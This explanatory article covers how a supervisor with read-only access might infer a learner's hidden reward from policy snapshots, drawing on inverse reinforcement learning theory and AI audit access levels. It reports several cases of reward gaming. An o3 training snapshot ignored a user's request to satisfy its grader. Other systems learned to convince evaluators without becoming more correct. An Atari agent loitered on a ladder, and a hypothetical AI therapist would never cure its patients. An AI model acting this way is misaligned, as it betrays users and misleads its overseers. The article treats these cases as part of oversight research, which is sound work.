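# Overseeing learning agents by inspecting behaviour when the reward function is hidden

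## What does the supervisor see, and what stays hidden?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner acts, receives a numerical score for how well it did, and changes so that it gets high scores more often. The rule that produces the scores is called the reward function. Engineers use reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk and to train language models to assist users and write code.

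The people who run the training can normally read the reward function, but suppose that a supervisor who has to judge the learner cannot. The supervisor may look at the learner from time to time, and each look yields a snapshot of the learner's way of behaving at that moment. (Engineers call a saved snapshot a checkpoint.) Training goes on changing the learner between looks, and the supervisor has no control over it. The supervisor has to work out from the snapshots what the training is pushing the learner towards.

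The closest established field is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Most IRL assumes that the observed agent has finished learning and acts about as well as it can. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its opening example, Bob watches his friend Alice learn a board game from her Japanese grandfather. Bob speaks only French and nobody can tell him the rules, so he tries to deduce them from the way Alice's play improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service that has to guess the tastes of a user who is still discovering them. Bob wants to infer the reward so he can win the game, and the film service wants to please its customer, but a supervisor would use the same inference to check what the training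 rewards.

An outside examiner of a company's language model can be allowed to query it at several stages of training but not to see the programs that score it. She can send any prompt as often as she likes and repeat it on later snapshots. An engineer watching another firm's warehouse robot learn to fetch boxes has a harder job. She sees where the robot goes and what it drops, but she cannot choose its situation or replay a moment, and its habits change while she is still estimating them. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes a different problem, posed by Paul Christiano, in which the overseer supplies the reward herself but struggles because the agent may know things about its own output that she does not.

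### The terms

Researchers describe the learner's situation as a Markov decision process, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the standard definitions. A state $s$ is the situation the learner is in, described fully enough to settle the odds of what happens next. An action $a$ is one of the moves open to it. The transition probabilities $\tau(s'|s,a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each such step. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Adding up the shrunken rewards gives the return:

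$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The supervisor inspects $\pi$ and wants to know the hidden reward function $R$. The action-value function, or Q-function, links the two. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

A robot is at a junction. The left corridor reaches its charger in three moves and the right corridor in five. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the move onto the charger, which gives 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.96$, the value that Jacq and colleagues used in a small grid world, going left is worth $-1 - 0.96 + 0.9216 \times 10$, or about 7.26. Going right is worth about 4.73, so a perfect agent would always go left.

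Learners make mistakes, and theorists often model the mistakes with the Boltzmann-rational policy:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

The agent takes better actions more often, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in $Q$ affect its choice. Here $Q$ assumes the best possible play after the first move. At the junction, the robot goes left 50% of the time when $\beta = 0$, 56% when $\beta = 0.1$, and 93% when $\beta = 1$. Adding the same amount to every action's $Q$ in a state doesn't change these percentages, which suggests that many rewards can fit one policy.

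The formula describes an agent that makes mistakes, but not one that learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress this distinction, so they add a second assumption that the learner acts on its own estimate of the values, which approaches the truth over time. Suppose a supervisor sees one snapshot of the learner go left 56% of the time and a later one 93%. A tenfold rise in $\beta$ would explain the change, but so would a tenfold rise in the learner's estimate of how much better left is, and the supervisor cannot tell from the percentages which occurred. Any inference from behaviour to reward therefore depends on a behavioural model, which is the supervisor's assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour.

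To say how far apart two policies are, the literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_2) = \sum_a \pi_1(a|s) \ln \frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)}$$

The divergence from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ is the average, over actions drawn from $\pi_1$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under $\pi_1$ to its probability under $\pi_2$. It is zero only when the policies agree. Its value depends on the order of the policies, and is about 0.50 from the 56% robot to the 93% robot but about 0.33 in the other direction. Jacq and colleagues use the divergence to compare successive policies of one learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it to grade an observer's guess at the reward. They compute the Boltzmann policy that the guessed reward would produce and measure its divergence from the one that the true reward would produce.

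Language models fit the same scheme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out the translation, which stands here beside the robot's.

| Term | Warehouse robot | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Position, load and surroundings | The prompt and all the text so far |
| Action | A motor command | The next token (a word or piece of one), from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 |
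| Transition | Physics, with some chance in it | The token joins the text |
| Reward | Often a number at every step | A score for the finished response |
| Discount | Usually below 1 | 1 |
| Policy | The robot's controller | The next-token probabilities the model already computes |

The examiner's job is mostly easier with a language model, because she knows the transitions exactly and can start from any state she can type. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an even simpler scheme, in which the whole response counts as one action and has no effect on which prompt comes next. The book also contrasts a textbook learner, which starts from random behaviour, with a language model, which starts reinforcement learning after long training on text. A habit that the examiner finds in a single snapshot may therefore be older than the reward she is trying to infer.

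### Reward, learned objective and intended goal

The reward function is part of the training system, stored on a server where someone could open it. In mathematics and programming it is often ordinary code, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives symbolic verifiers and unit-test suites as examples. In training on human feedback it is usually a second neural network, the reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer.

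The learned objective is what the trained policy actually pursues, and no file contains it in readable form. The supervisor's goals are distinct from that objective and may also differ from the developer's, since the supervisor may care about things the developer never tried to reward.

The goal a developer intends, the goal the developer gives the system and the goal the system learns can differ in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a gap between the first two goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In the report's example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place.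 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The coin agent could mislead a supervisor whether or not they could read the reward. Someone who read the reward function would have found "collect the coin" and mispredicted the agent. From the training levels alone, a supervisor could have inferred a reward for reaching that spot, which would have predicted the agent's behaviour correctly but misidentified the reward. The broader question of what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar surroundings, called *goal generalisation*, is now studied experimentally in its own right. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those of its training, and presents a method for predicting their behaviour that fits the results well. However, the method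 relies on knowledge of the training pipeline, and a supervisor who cannot see the reward lacks a central part of that knowledge.

A language model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. High scores don't prove reward-seeking, because a model can earn them without representing a grader. Good behaviour doesn't rule it out either, because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's intention produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

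A supervisor can tell them apart only when they conflict. In one transcript the team chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model, a late snapshot from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader.

Much of IRL theory treats the reward and the learned objective as the same thing. Jacq and colleagues, for example, assume that the reward function motivates the learner's behaviour. That is reasonable for a small agent in a grid world with a known learning rule, but it could be false for a large network. Strictly, IRL recovers a reward that would explain the behaviour, which may not be the reward on the company's server.

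### Depths of access

Read-only access is permission to observe the learner without changing it. It varies in depth, and the usual names for the levels come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and study outputs, one with grey-box access also gets limited internal information, and one with white-box access can see the full system.

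A supervisor with the least access sees only sampled behaviour, which is what the learner did, with no record of what else it might have done. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a pure case of this. A bandit problem has a single state, and the learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to discover. The observer sees the sequence of choices but not the payoffs or the probabilities behind the choices. It therefore tries to infer the learner's current beliefs about the payoffs rather than the true payoffs, because those beliefs govern what the learner does while it is still learning. The beliefs may be biased, in which case an observer who recovers them perfectly also recovers the bias.

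Someone examining a language model has more freedom than this, even with only black-box access, because she chooses the prompts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also class sampling checkpoints from various points in training as black-box access. So a supervisor can have a long series of snapshots and still see only each one's outputs.

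A supervisor with grey-box access can also see the exact action probabilities, which save her a great deal of sampling. If a snapshot gives a certain response once in a thousand tries on average, she has a 37% chance of never seeing it in a thousand samples. With the probabilities, she can look up how likely it is. Charnock and colleagues note more generally that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's tendencies directly and with less variance.

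Exact probabilities are also useful for reward inference because the formulas contain logarithms of probabilities. An action that never appeared in the sample has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Jacq and colleagues tested their method both with exact policies and with batches of 1,000 sampled state-action pairs per update. In the sampled case, the observer had to estimate the policies before inferring the reward. Even with exact probabilities, some sampling is still necessary, because they give the chance of one particular string of words. Estimating the chance that a model will lie, in any wording, takes many samples.

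The deepest level of access is to the network's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and its activations, the numbers that pass through it as it computes. A supervisor with the weights can calculate the policy in any state, so in principle none of the snapshot's behaviour is hidden from her, though she may still not understand why the network computes what it does.

The published access scales combine permission to inspect a model with permission to change it. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning, which is further training by the examiner, in white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues allow some of it even at the grey-box level. Fine-tuning a copy would leave the learner itself untouched, but a supervisor limited to observation cannot do even that. Højmark and colleagues needed permission to fine-tune because they trained two copies of the same snapshot to hold opposite beliefs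 about the grader, then compared how the copies behaved.

Reward access, meaning permission to read the reward function, is separate from all these depths. The unit tests or reward model that scored a learner are separate programs from the learner, so a supervisor can have all of the policy's weights and none of the reward code. She could also have the reward code and never see the learner act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats black-, gray- and white-box access as cumulative, and separates them from "outside-the-box" access to, for example, training data, training details and source code. A reward function could fall under training details or source code, but it isn't listed separately. Charnock and colleagues don't list it either. In their scheme, the information an examiner might receive covers training data, deployment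 configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. An examiner could get all of that, along with full white-box access, and still not know what the training rewarded.

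## How much does one finished policy reveal about its reward?

Suppose that training is over and the supervisor knows exactly what the learner's policy is in every state, how the environment responds to each action, and that the learner collects as much of the hidden reward as possible. She still can't work out the reward. She can only narrow it down to a set of rewards that would all have produced the same policy. How much this limits her depends on how large the set is and whether its members disagree about anything she needs to predict.

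### The rewards that fit

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described this set for the simple case where the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state and the learner always takes an optimal action. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the learner follows its policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ in every state. The value of a state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$.

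The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it would pay. In every state, the policy's own action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. The reward for the current state drops out of the comparison, because the learner collects it whatever it does next. That leaves Ng and Russell's condition, which has to hold in every state and for every action $a$:

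$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy in any environment. Every policy is optimal because the learner gets the same reward whatever it does. The same is true of any constant reward.

The rewards that satisfy the condition make up the feasible reward set. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the condition is a list of linear inequalities, so the set is a convex region with flat sides. If $R$ is in the set, so are $2R$, $R + 5$, and any average of $R$ with another member.

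Ng and Russell called the size of this set degeneracy, and dealt with it by picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a standard linear program can find quickly. This is a sensible choice for an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert, but only a guess for a supervisor, because nothing in the learner's behaviour suggests that the true reward has a wide margin.

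### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards a policy fails to separate, allowing the reward to depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. For an optimal policy, the recipe starts by assigning any number $\Psi(s)$ to each state. A reward then fits if, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma \Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

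with equality for the best actions and only for them. (The result assumes that the policy gives some probability to every action that ties for best.) The $\Psi$ values can be anything, and so can the amount by which the inferior actions fall short. If a robot never drives into people, the penalty for doing so might be a million points or a thousandth of a point.

A Boltzmann-rational learner's policy reveals more about its reward, because the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the learner makes it. If the supervisor knows $\beta$, she can calculate the exact gap between two actions' $Q$ values by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and dividing by $\beta$. Skalse and colleagues proved that she still cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward.

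One way to change the reward without changing the policy is $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. For example, if a move ends in one of two places with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 produce the same policy as rewards of 2 and 2. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value.

The other is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

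$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The learner receives the discounted potential of a state when it arrives and loses the state's potential when it leaves. Over a long run these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. That potential is subtracted from the return of every action available there, so the learner's preferences among those actions don't change.

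An example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the learner where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. Reward $R$ pays 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. Shaping $R$ with a potential of 0 at A and 10 at B gives a reward $R'$ that looks very different.

| Move | $R$ | $R'$ | $Q$ under $R$ | $Q$ under $R'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
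| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

$R$ rewards the learner for being in B. $R'$ rewards it for entering B and penalises it for leaving. Under both rewards, going is worth 0.9 more than staying when the learner is in A, and staying is worth 1.9 more than going when it is in B. A perfect learner therefore goes to B and stays there under either reward, while a Boltzmann-rational learner with $\beta = 1$ leaves A 71% of the time and stays in B 87% of the time. The supervisor could not identify the reward from any number of observations in this environment.

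Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula that generates all the rewards that fit. Their learner is entropy-regularised, which means that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. Its policy looks like the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that its values allow for its own randomness later on. Take any such policy $\pi$ and choose any function $v$ that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward then has $\pi$ as its best policy and $v$ as its value function:

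$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s'|s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

Suppose an entropy-regularised learner with $\lambda = 1$ leaves A 71% of the time and stays in B 87% of the time, as above. Setting $v$ to 0 in both states makes each action's reward the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.34 for leaving A and −0.14 for staying in B. Setting $v$ to 0 at A and 10 at B gives a reward of −9.34 for leaving A, 0.86 for staying in B and 7.96 for leaving B. Under this second reward, the learner still usually leaves A despite losing more than nine points, and usually stays in B despite the much larger immediate reward for leaving, because B's long-run value is so high.

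So much freedom remains because the policy contains fewer independent numbers than the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ unknown. For a robot with 1,000 positions and four moves, the policy supplies 3,000 numbers and the reward has 4,000. The remaining 1,000 are the values in $v$. Changing $v$ has the same effect as potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states, so this result agrees with that of Skalse and colleagues.

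Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, since either can make an action attractive. They note that many popular IRL methods resolve this implicitly. Treating the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward in effect sets $v$ to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the learner ignores future rewards.

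Knowing something about the form of the reward can help a great deal. If the reward depends only on the state, the learner's choices must follow from $v$ alone, and often no $v$ fits them. In the two-state example, the odds of leaving A imply that B is worth 1 more than A, while the odds of staying in B imply a difference of about 2.1. The supervisor could conclude that the reward depends on the action, if she is right about how the learner chooses.

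Where a state-only reward does fit, one policy can be enough to determine it up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments and for those with enough independent actions, provided in both cases that all the states form one linked group. Two states are linked if a single state has actions leading to each of them. An environment that alternates strictly between day states and night states fails this condition, and adding $c$ to every daytime reward while subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night-time one would not change the learner's behaviour.

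### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, any reward in the feasible set will do. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. A supervisor who wants to know the best policy in the environment she has been watching can use $R$ or $R'$, because under either one she would expect the learner in B.

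Much practical IRL works under roughly these conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Such a recommender needs a reward that ranks the available routes correctly, even if it differs from the travellers' actual reward.

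Even in a fixed environment, this reassurance depends on how the learner discounts the future. The results above assume exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. People seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward at time $t$ a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, which can make their preferences reverse as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership with a reward of −1, a workout with a reward of −16 and a later benefit of 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth 1 to someone who hasn't joined yet. Once they have joined, the workout and its benefit are worth −1, so they go home. The paper proves that, for learners with any non-exponential discounting, behaviour is in general too ambiguous to identify even the correct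 optimal policy. This matters less for most engineered learners, which use exponential discounting.

A larger change is to alter the environment. Suppose "go" stops working in A, so a learner that tries it stays in A. Under $R$, the learner in B still stays there, because it earns 1 per step.

Under $R'$ the learner earns 9 each time it tries to leave A, whether or not the move succeeds. Repeating the failed move forever is worth $9/(1-0.9) = 90$. From B, the learner can take the penalty of 10 to reach A and start repeating the failed move at the next step. This is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times 90 = 71$, whereas staying in B forever is worth 0. The learner therefore leaves B and keeps trying to leave A without succeeding. A supervisor who had settled on $R$ after watching the original environment would not have expected this.

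The trouble arises because $R'$ gives the learner 9 for trying "go" in A, even when the move fails and the learner remains there. Potential shaping keeps the best policy the same in every environment, as long as the shaping term is recomputed from the state the learner actually reaches. A failed move would then earn $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, and the learner would stay in B. But "go" always worked in the original environment, so a reward of 9 for trying and a reward of 9 for arriving produce the same behaviour there, and an overseer cannot tell from the policy which one the programmers wrote.

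Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this. For any two environments and any target rewards, one for each state and action, there is a reward function that fits the policy perfectly in the old environment but whose average in the new one equals the target wherever the transition probabilities differ. The differences can be small. Suppose a robot crossing a wet floor slips 10% of the time, and its reward is 90 for slipping and −10 for staying upright. The average is zero, so the robot behaves as if crossing the floor earned it nothing. If the chance of slipping rises to 20%, the average rises to 10 and the robot has a reason to seek out wet floors.

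This stronger result relies on rewards that depend on where the learner ends up. If the supervisor knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible and the slipping robot example no longer works. The two-state example still works because its ambiguity comes from shaping. Its $R'$ is also realistic, since engineers often add this kind of reward for progress to speed up learning.

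Economists ran into the same problem decades ago. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to old behaviour will mislead anyone planning a reform. Rawat and Rust describe a recent case in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data provide little evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the buyers' preferences first and then simulated the alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions used to single out one set of preferences, and Rawat and Rust list this problem, known as identification, among the challenges that economics and IRL still share.

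### Means treated as ends

$R'$ rewards the learner for travelling to B, when the goal was to be there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a similar error, in which a reward function rewards a state because good outcomes tend to follow it. They show that a small error of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. The learner spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching a stepping stone, which gives a reward of $-1$. From there it can stay indefinitely or move to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

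With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, the best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.19 per step on average. Suppose the reward function mistakenly pays 1 for the stepping stone. Under this mistaken reward, moving on to the goal earns only about 0.21 per step, because each visit to the goal means another long wait in the common state. Staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, so the learner stays. Its true average is −1, the lowest that any policy can get.

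Marklund and colleagues trace the error to a common way of training reward models. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the model is trained as if they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may instead prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, a learner trained on that reward ends up on the stepping stone once $M$ is slightly above 1.

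Something close to this happened with agents that learned Atari games from human feedback (Ibarz et al., 2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It kept receiving reward there, whereas reaching the key would have ended the level and any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make it vulnerable. The most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and some state that usually leads to them is easy to revisit but gives little reward itself. A hypothetical AI therapist has both. Its patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute at a time, and a cured patient stops coming, so a therapist rewarded for each short success could collect the most reward by never curing anyone. But the theorems cover only the three-state example, and the researchers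 expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real reward models.

Potential shaping also gives credit for promising states, but it does not cause this damage when done properly. Unlike the faulty rewards, which give credit again on every step, it subtracts the credit for a state when the learner leaves, so the learner gains nothing by going round in circles.

The error can be in the hidden reward or in the supervisor's own inference about it. If it is in the reward, a learner that loiters somewhere useless is a valuable clue. If the supervisor watches a learner climb the ladder every time and concludes that the reward is for climbing, she has made the same mistake as the people who trained the Atari agents' reward, and the mistake will show when someone moves the key.

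### Choosing what to inspect

A supervisor who can change the environment can learn more, because a change can separate rewards that looked the same before. Amin and Singh built their analysis on this idea, dividing the ambiguity into a representational part, which no experiment can remove, and an experimental part, which comes from watching too few environments.

The representational part is mostly harmless, because multiplying a state reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment. The zero reward is also part of this ambiguity. It fits any behaviour in any number of environments, so the supervisor has to rule it out by assumption.

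Amin and Singh illustrate the experimental part with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. There may be a reward only at x, or there may also be a small one at a square y on the way. When the walls are moved, the agent goes out of its way to visit y, which shows that y carries a reward too. In a further maze, the agent prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, so the observer learns something about the relative size of the two rewards.

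An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs very few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the best state, and a similar process of elimination finds the worst.

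In each remaining state, the procedure then lets the agent either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The agent's choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the gamble's average reward, and the experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ and repeats the test. With $d$ states and a desired accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For 100 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, about two dozen experiments are enough.

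Amin and Singh acknowledge that few supervisors could rebuild the world like this. They also consider an experimenter who has a fixed set of environments and at each step picks the one guaranteed to remove the most from the feasible set. This greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan to do almost as well. They tested this rule on mazes of 100 squares in which one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer could move only the walls. With a single maze, the best of many attempts still got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average, half the largest reward.

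For entropy-regularised learners, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues suppose that the observer sees the best policy for the same reward in two environments, with transition probabilities $\tau$ and $\tilde\tau$ and discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s'|s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde\tau(s'|s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

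can hold for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. If so, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, or else show that no single reward explains both. The scale is no longer in doubt, because the known weight $\lambda$ on randomness provides a unit of measurement.

The two-state example passes this test. Let the second environment be the one in which "go" fails in A. For staying in A, the equation gives $0.1\,w(A) = 0.1\,\tilde w(A)$, so $w(A) = \tilde w(A)$. For going from A, it gives $w(A) - 0.9\,w(B) = 0.1\,\tilde w(A)$, so $w(A) = w(B)$. Since $w$ is therefore constant, a supervisor who saw the learner's best policy both with and without the fault could tell $R$ from $R'$. Changing only the discount factor, say from 0.9 to 0.5, would also work here.

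One broken move is enough because there are only two states. If the discount factor stays the same, each changed move adds at most one equation, and forcing a function on $n$ states to be constant takes $n-1$ equations. For a robot with 1,000 positions, the second environment would have to change the effects of at least 999 combinations of position and action. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the second environment fails to reveal the true reward when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, which then explains everything the observer has seen.

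Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments only barely satisfy the condition, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. An observer who estimates the policies from samples therefore needs environments that differ substantially.

A known deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. A learner with one step left has almost no future to consider, so its choices depend more on the immediate reward. Comparing them with its choices at earlier steps helps separate immediate reward from expected future reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward function is the same at every step, the observer knows the final payoff, and the learner's possible routes differ enough in how they divide its time among the states.

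Later work studies which environments to choose and how much data they require. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. One layout leaves a strictly larger feasible set than the other, even with unlimited feedback. A reward learned in this less informative layout can fail in the other, while one learned in the more informative layout works in both. So a supervisor might learn more from one well-chosen environment than from many samples of a bad one.

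*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the ones that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee covers transfer to any environment, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments were available for study. In the paper's experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

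The observer also needs to have seen how the learner behaves in states it usually avoids, because it may spend its time there in a new environment. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) eases this requirement by pooling data from several agents that share an environment but have different rewards. No agent has to visit every state as long as the others visit the ones it misses. The method assumes that the rewards are combinations of a few shared components, which may be reasonable for one company's related products but is hard to check when all the rewards are hidden.

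A supervisor often can't choose the situations in which she observes an agent. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that she then can't be sure of identifying the reward, since the same task might keep recurring, but she can still learn to predict the correct behaviour. In the paper's set-up, an observer proposes a policy for each new task and sees the correct one only after making a serious mistake. For any sequence of tasks, the number of such mistakes is at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is roughly the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss that doesn't count as serious. The guarantee requires a person who knows the true reward well enough to say when a mistake is serious, and a supervisor has no such person to consult when the reward is hidden.

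All these results about several environments also assume that the learner acts well in each of them. Amin and Singh's agent sees the new walls and plans a new route, but a snapshot of a trained network may not. If the supervisor breaks the "go" action after training has finished, a simple learner trained on $R'$ will still stay in B because it learned to, as would one trained on $R$, so the experiment won't show her which reward it was trained on. To get the second policy that the theory requires, somebody has to train the learner further on the same hidden reward, either in the second environment or with the second discount factor, and a supervisor with read-only access can't order that training.

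Typing a new prompt into a language model is an even weaker experiment. It puts the model in a different state of the same environment, which helps the examiner learn the policy but doesn't distinguish between the rewards consistent with it. She comes closer to Amin and Singh's experimenter when the model uses tools and she controls what they return, because she can then make an action fail that used to succeed. She would have to establish separately whether the model responds by pursuing its reward in a new way or by repeating what it learned to do before.

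## What does watching the policy change add?

A supervisor with read-only access can't order more training, but as training continues, each new snapshot shows her how the hidden reward has changed the policy since the last one. She can also see how quickly the learner gives up each mistake, whereas a finished policy may show only that it avoids an action.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, trace this idea to Stuart Russell, who asked in 1998 whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". They answer the question for bandits, where the learner keeps choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Once it has finished learning, it picks the best option every time, so an observer can't tell from its choices how good the others are. An observer can tell more while it is still learning, because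 it soon drops a terrible option but keeps going back to one nearly as good as the best.

A common learning rule shows how an observer can use changes in a learner's choices to infer hidden rewards. The learner takes each option's average payoff so far, adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the option more often, and picks the option with the highest total. When it returns to a neglected option, that option's total has just overtaken the favourite's, so the two totals are about equal. An observer who knows the rule can calculate both bonuses by counting the learner's choices. The difference between the bonuses at that point roughly equals the difference between the average payoffs.

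Guo and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the rule and the best option's payoff can estimate the other payoffs more and more accurately as the learner continues. The estimates improve slowly, however, because a good learner rarely tries bad options, and no method can guarantee an average error below $1/(16\sqrt{n})$ for an option that the learner tries $n$ times on average.

Some learners improve without revealing how much better one option is than another. Suppose a learner tries the options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the most rewarding one. Its choices during the trial period don't depend on the rewards, so the supervisor finds out only which option was best. To infer the size of the differences, the supervisor needs a learner whose rewards affect how its behaviour changes during learning, as well as which option it finally chooses.

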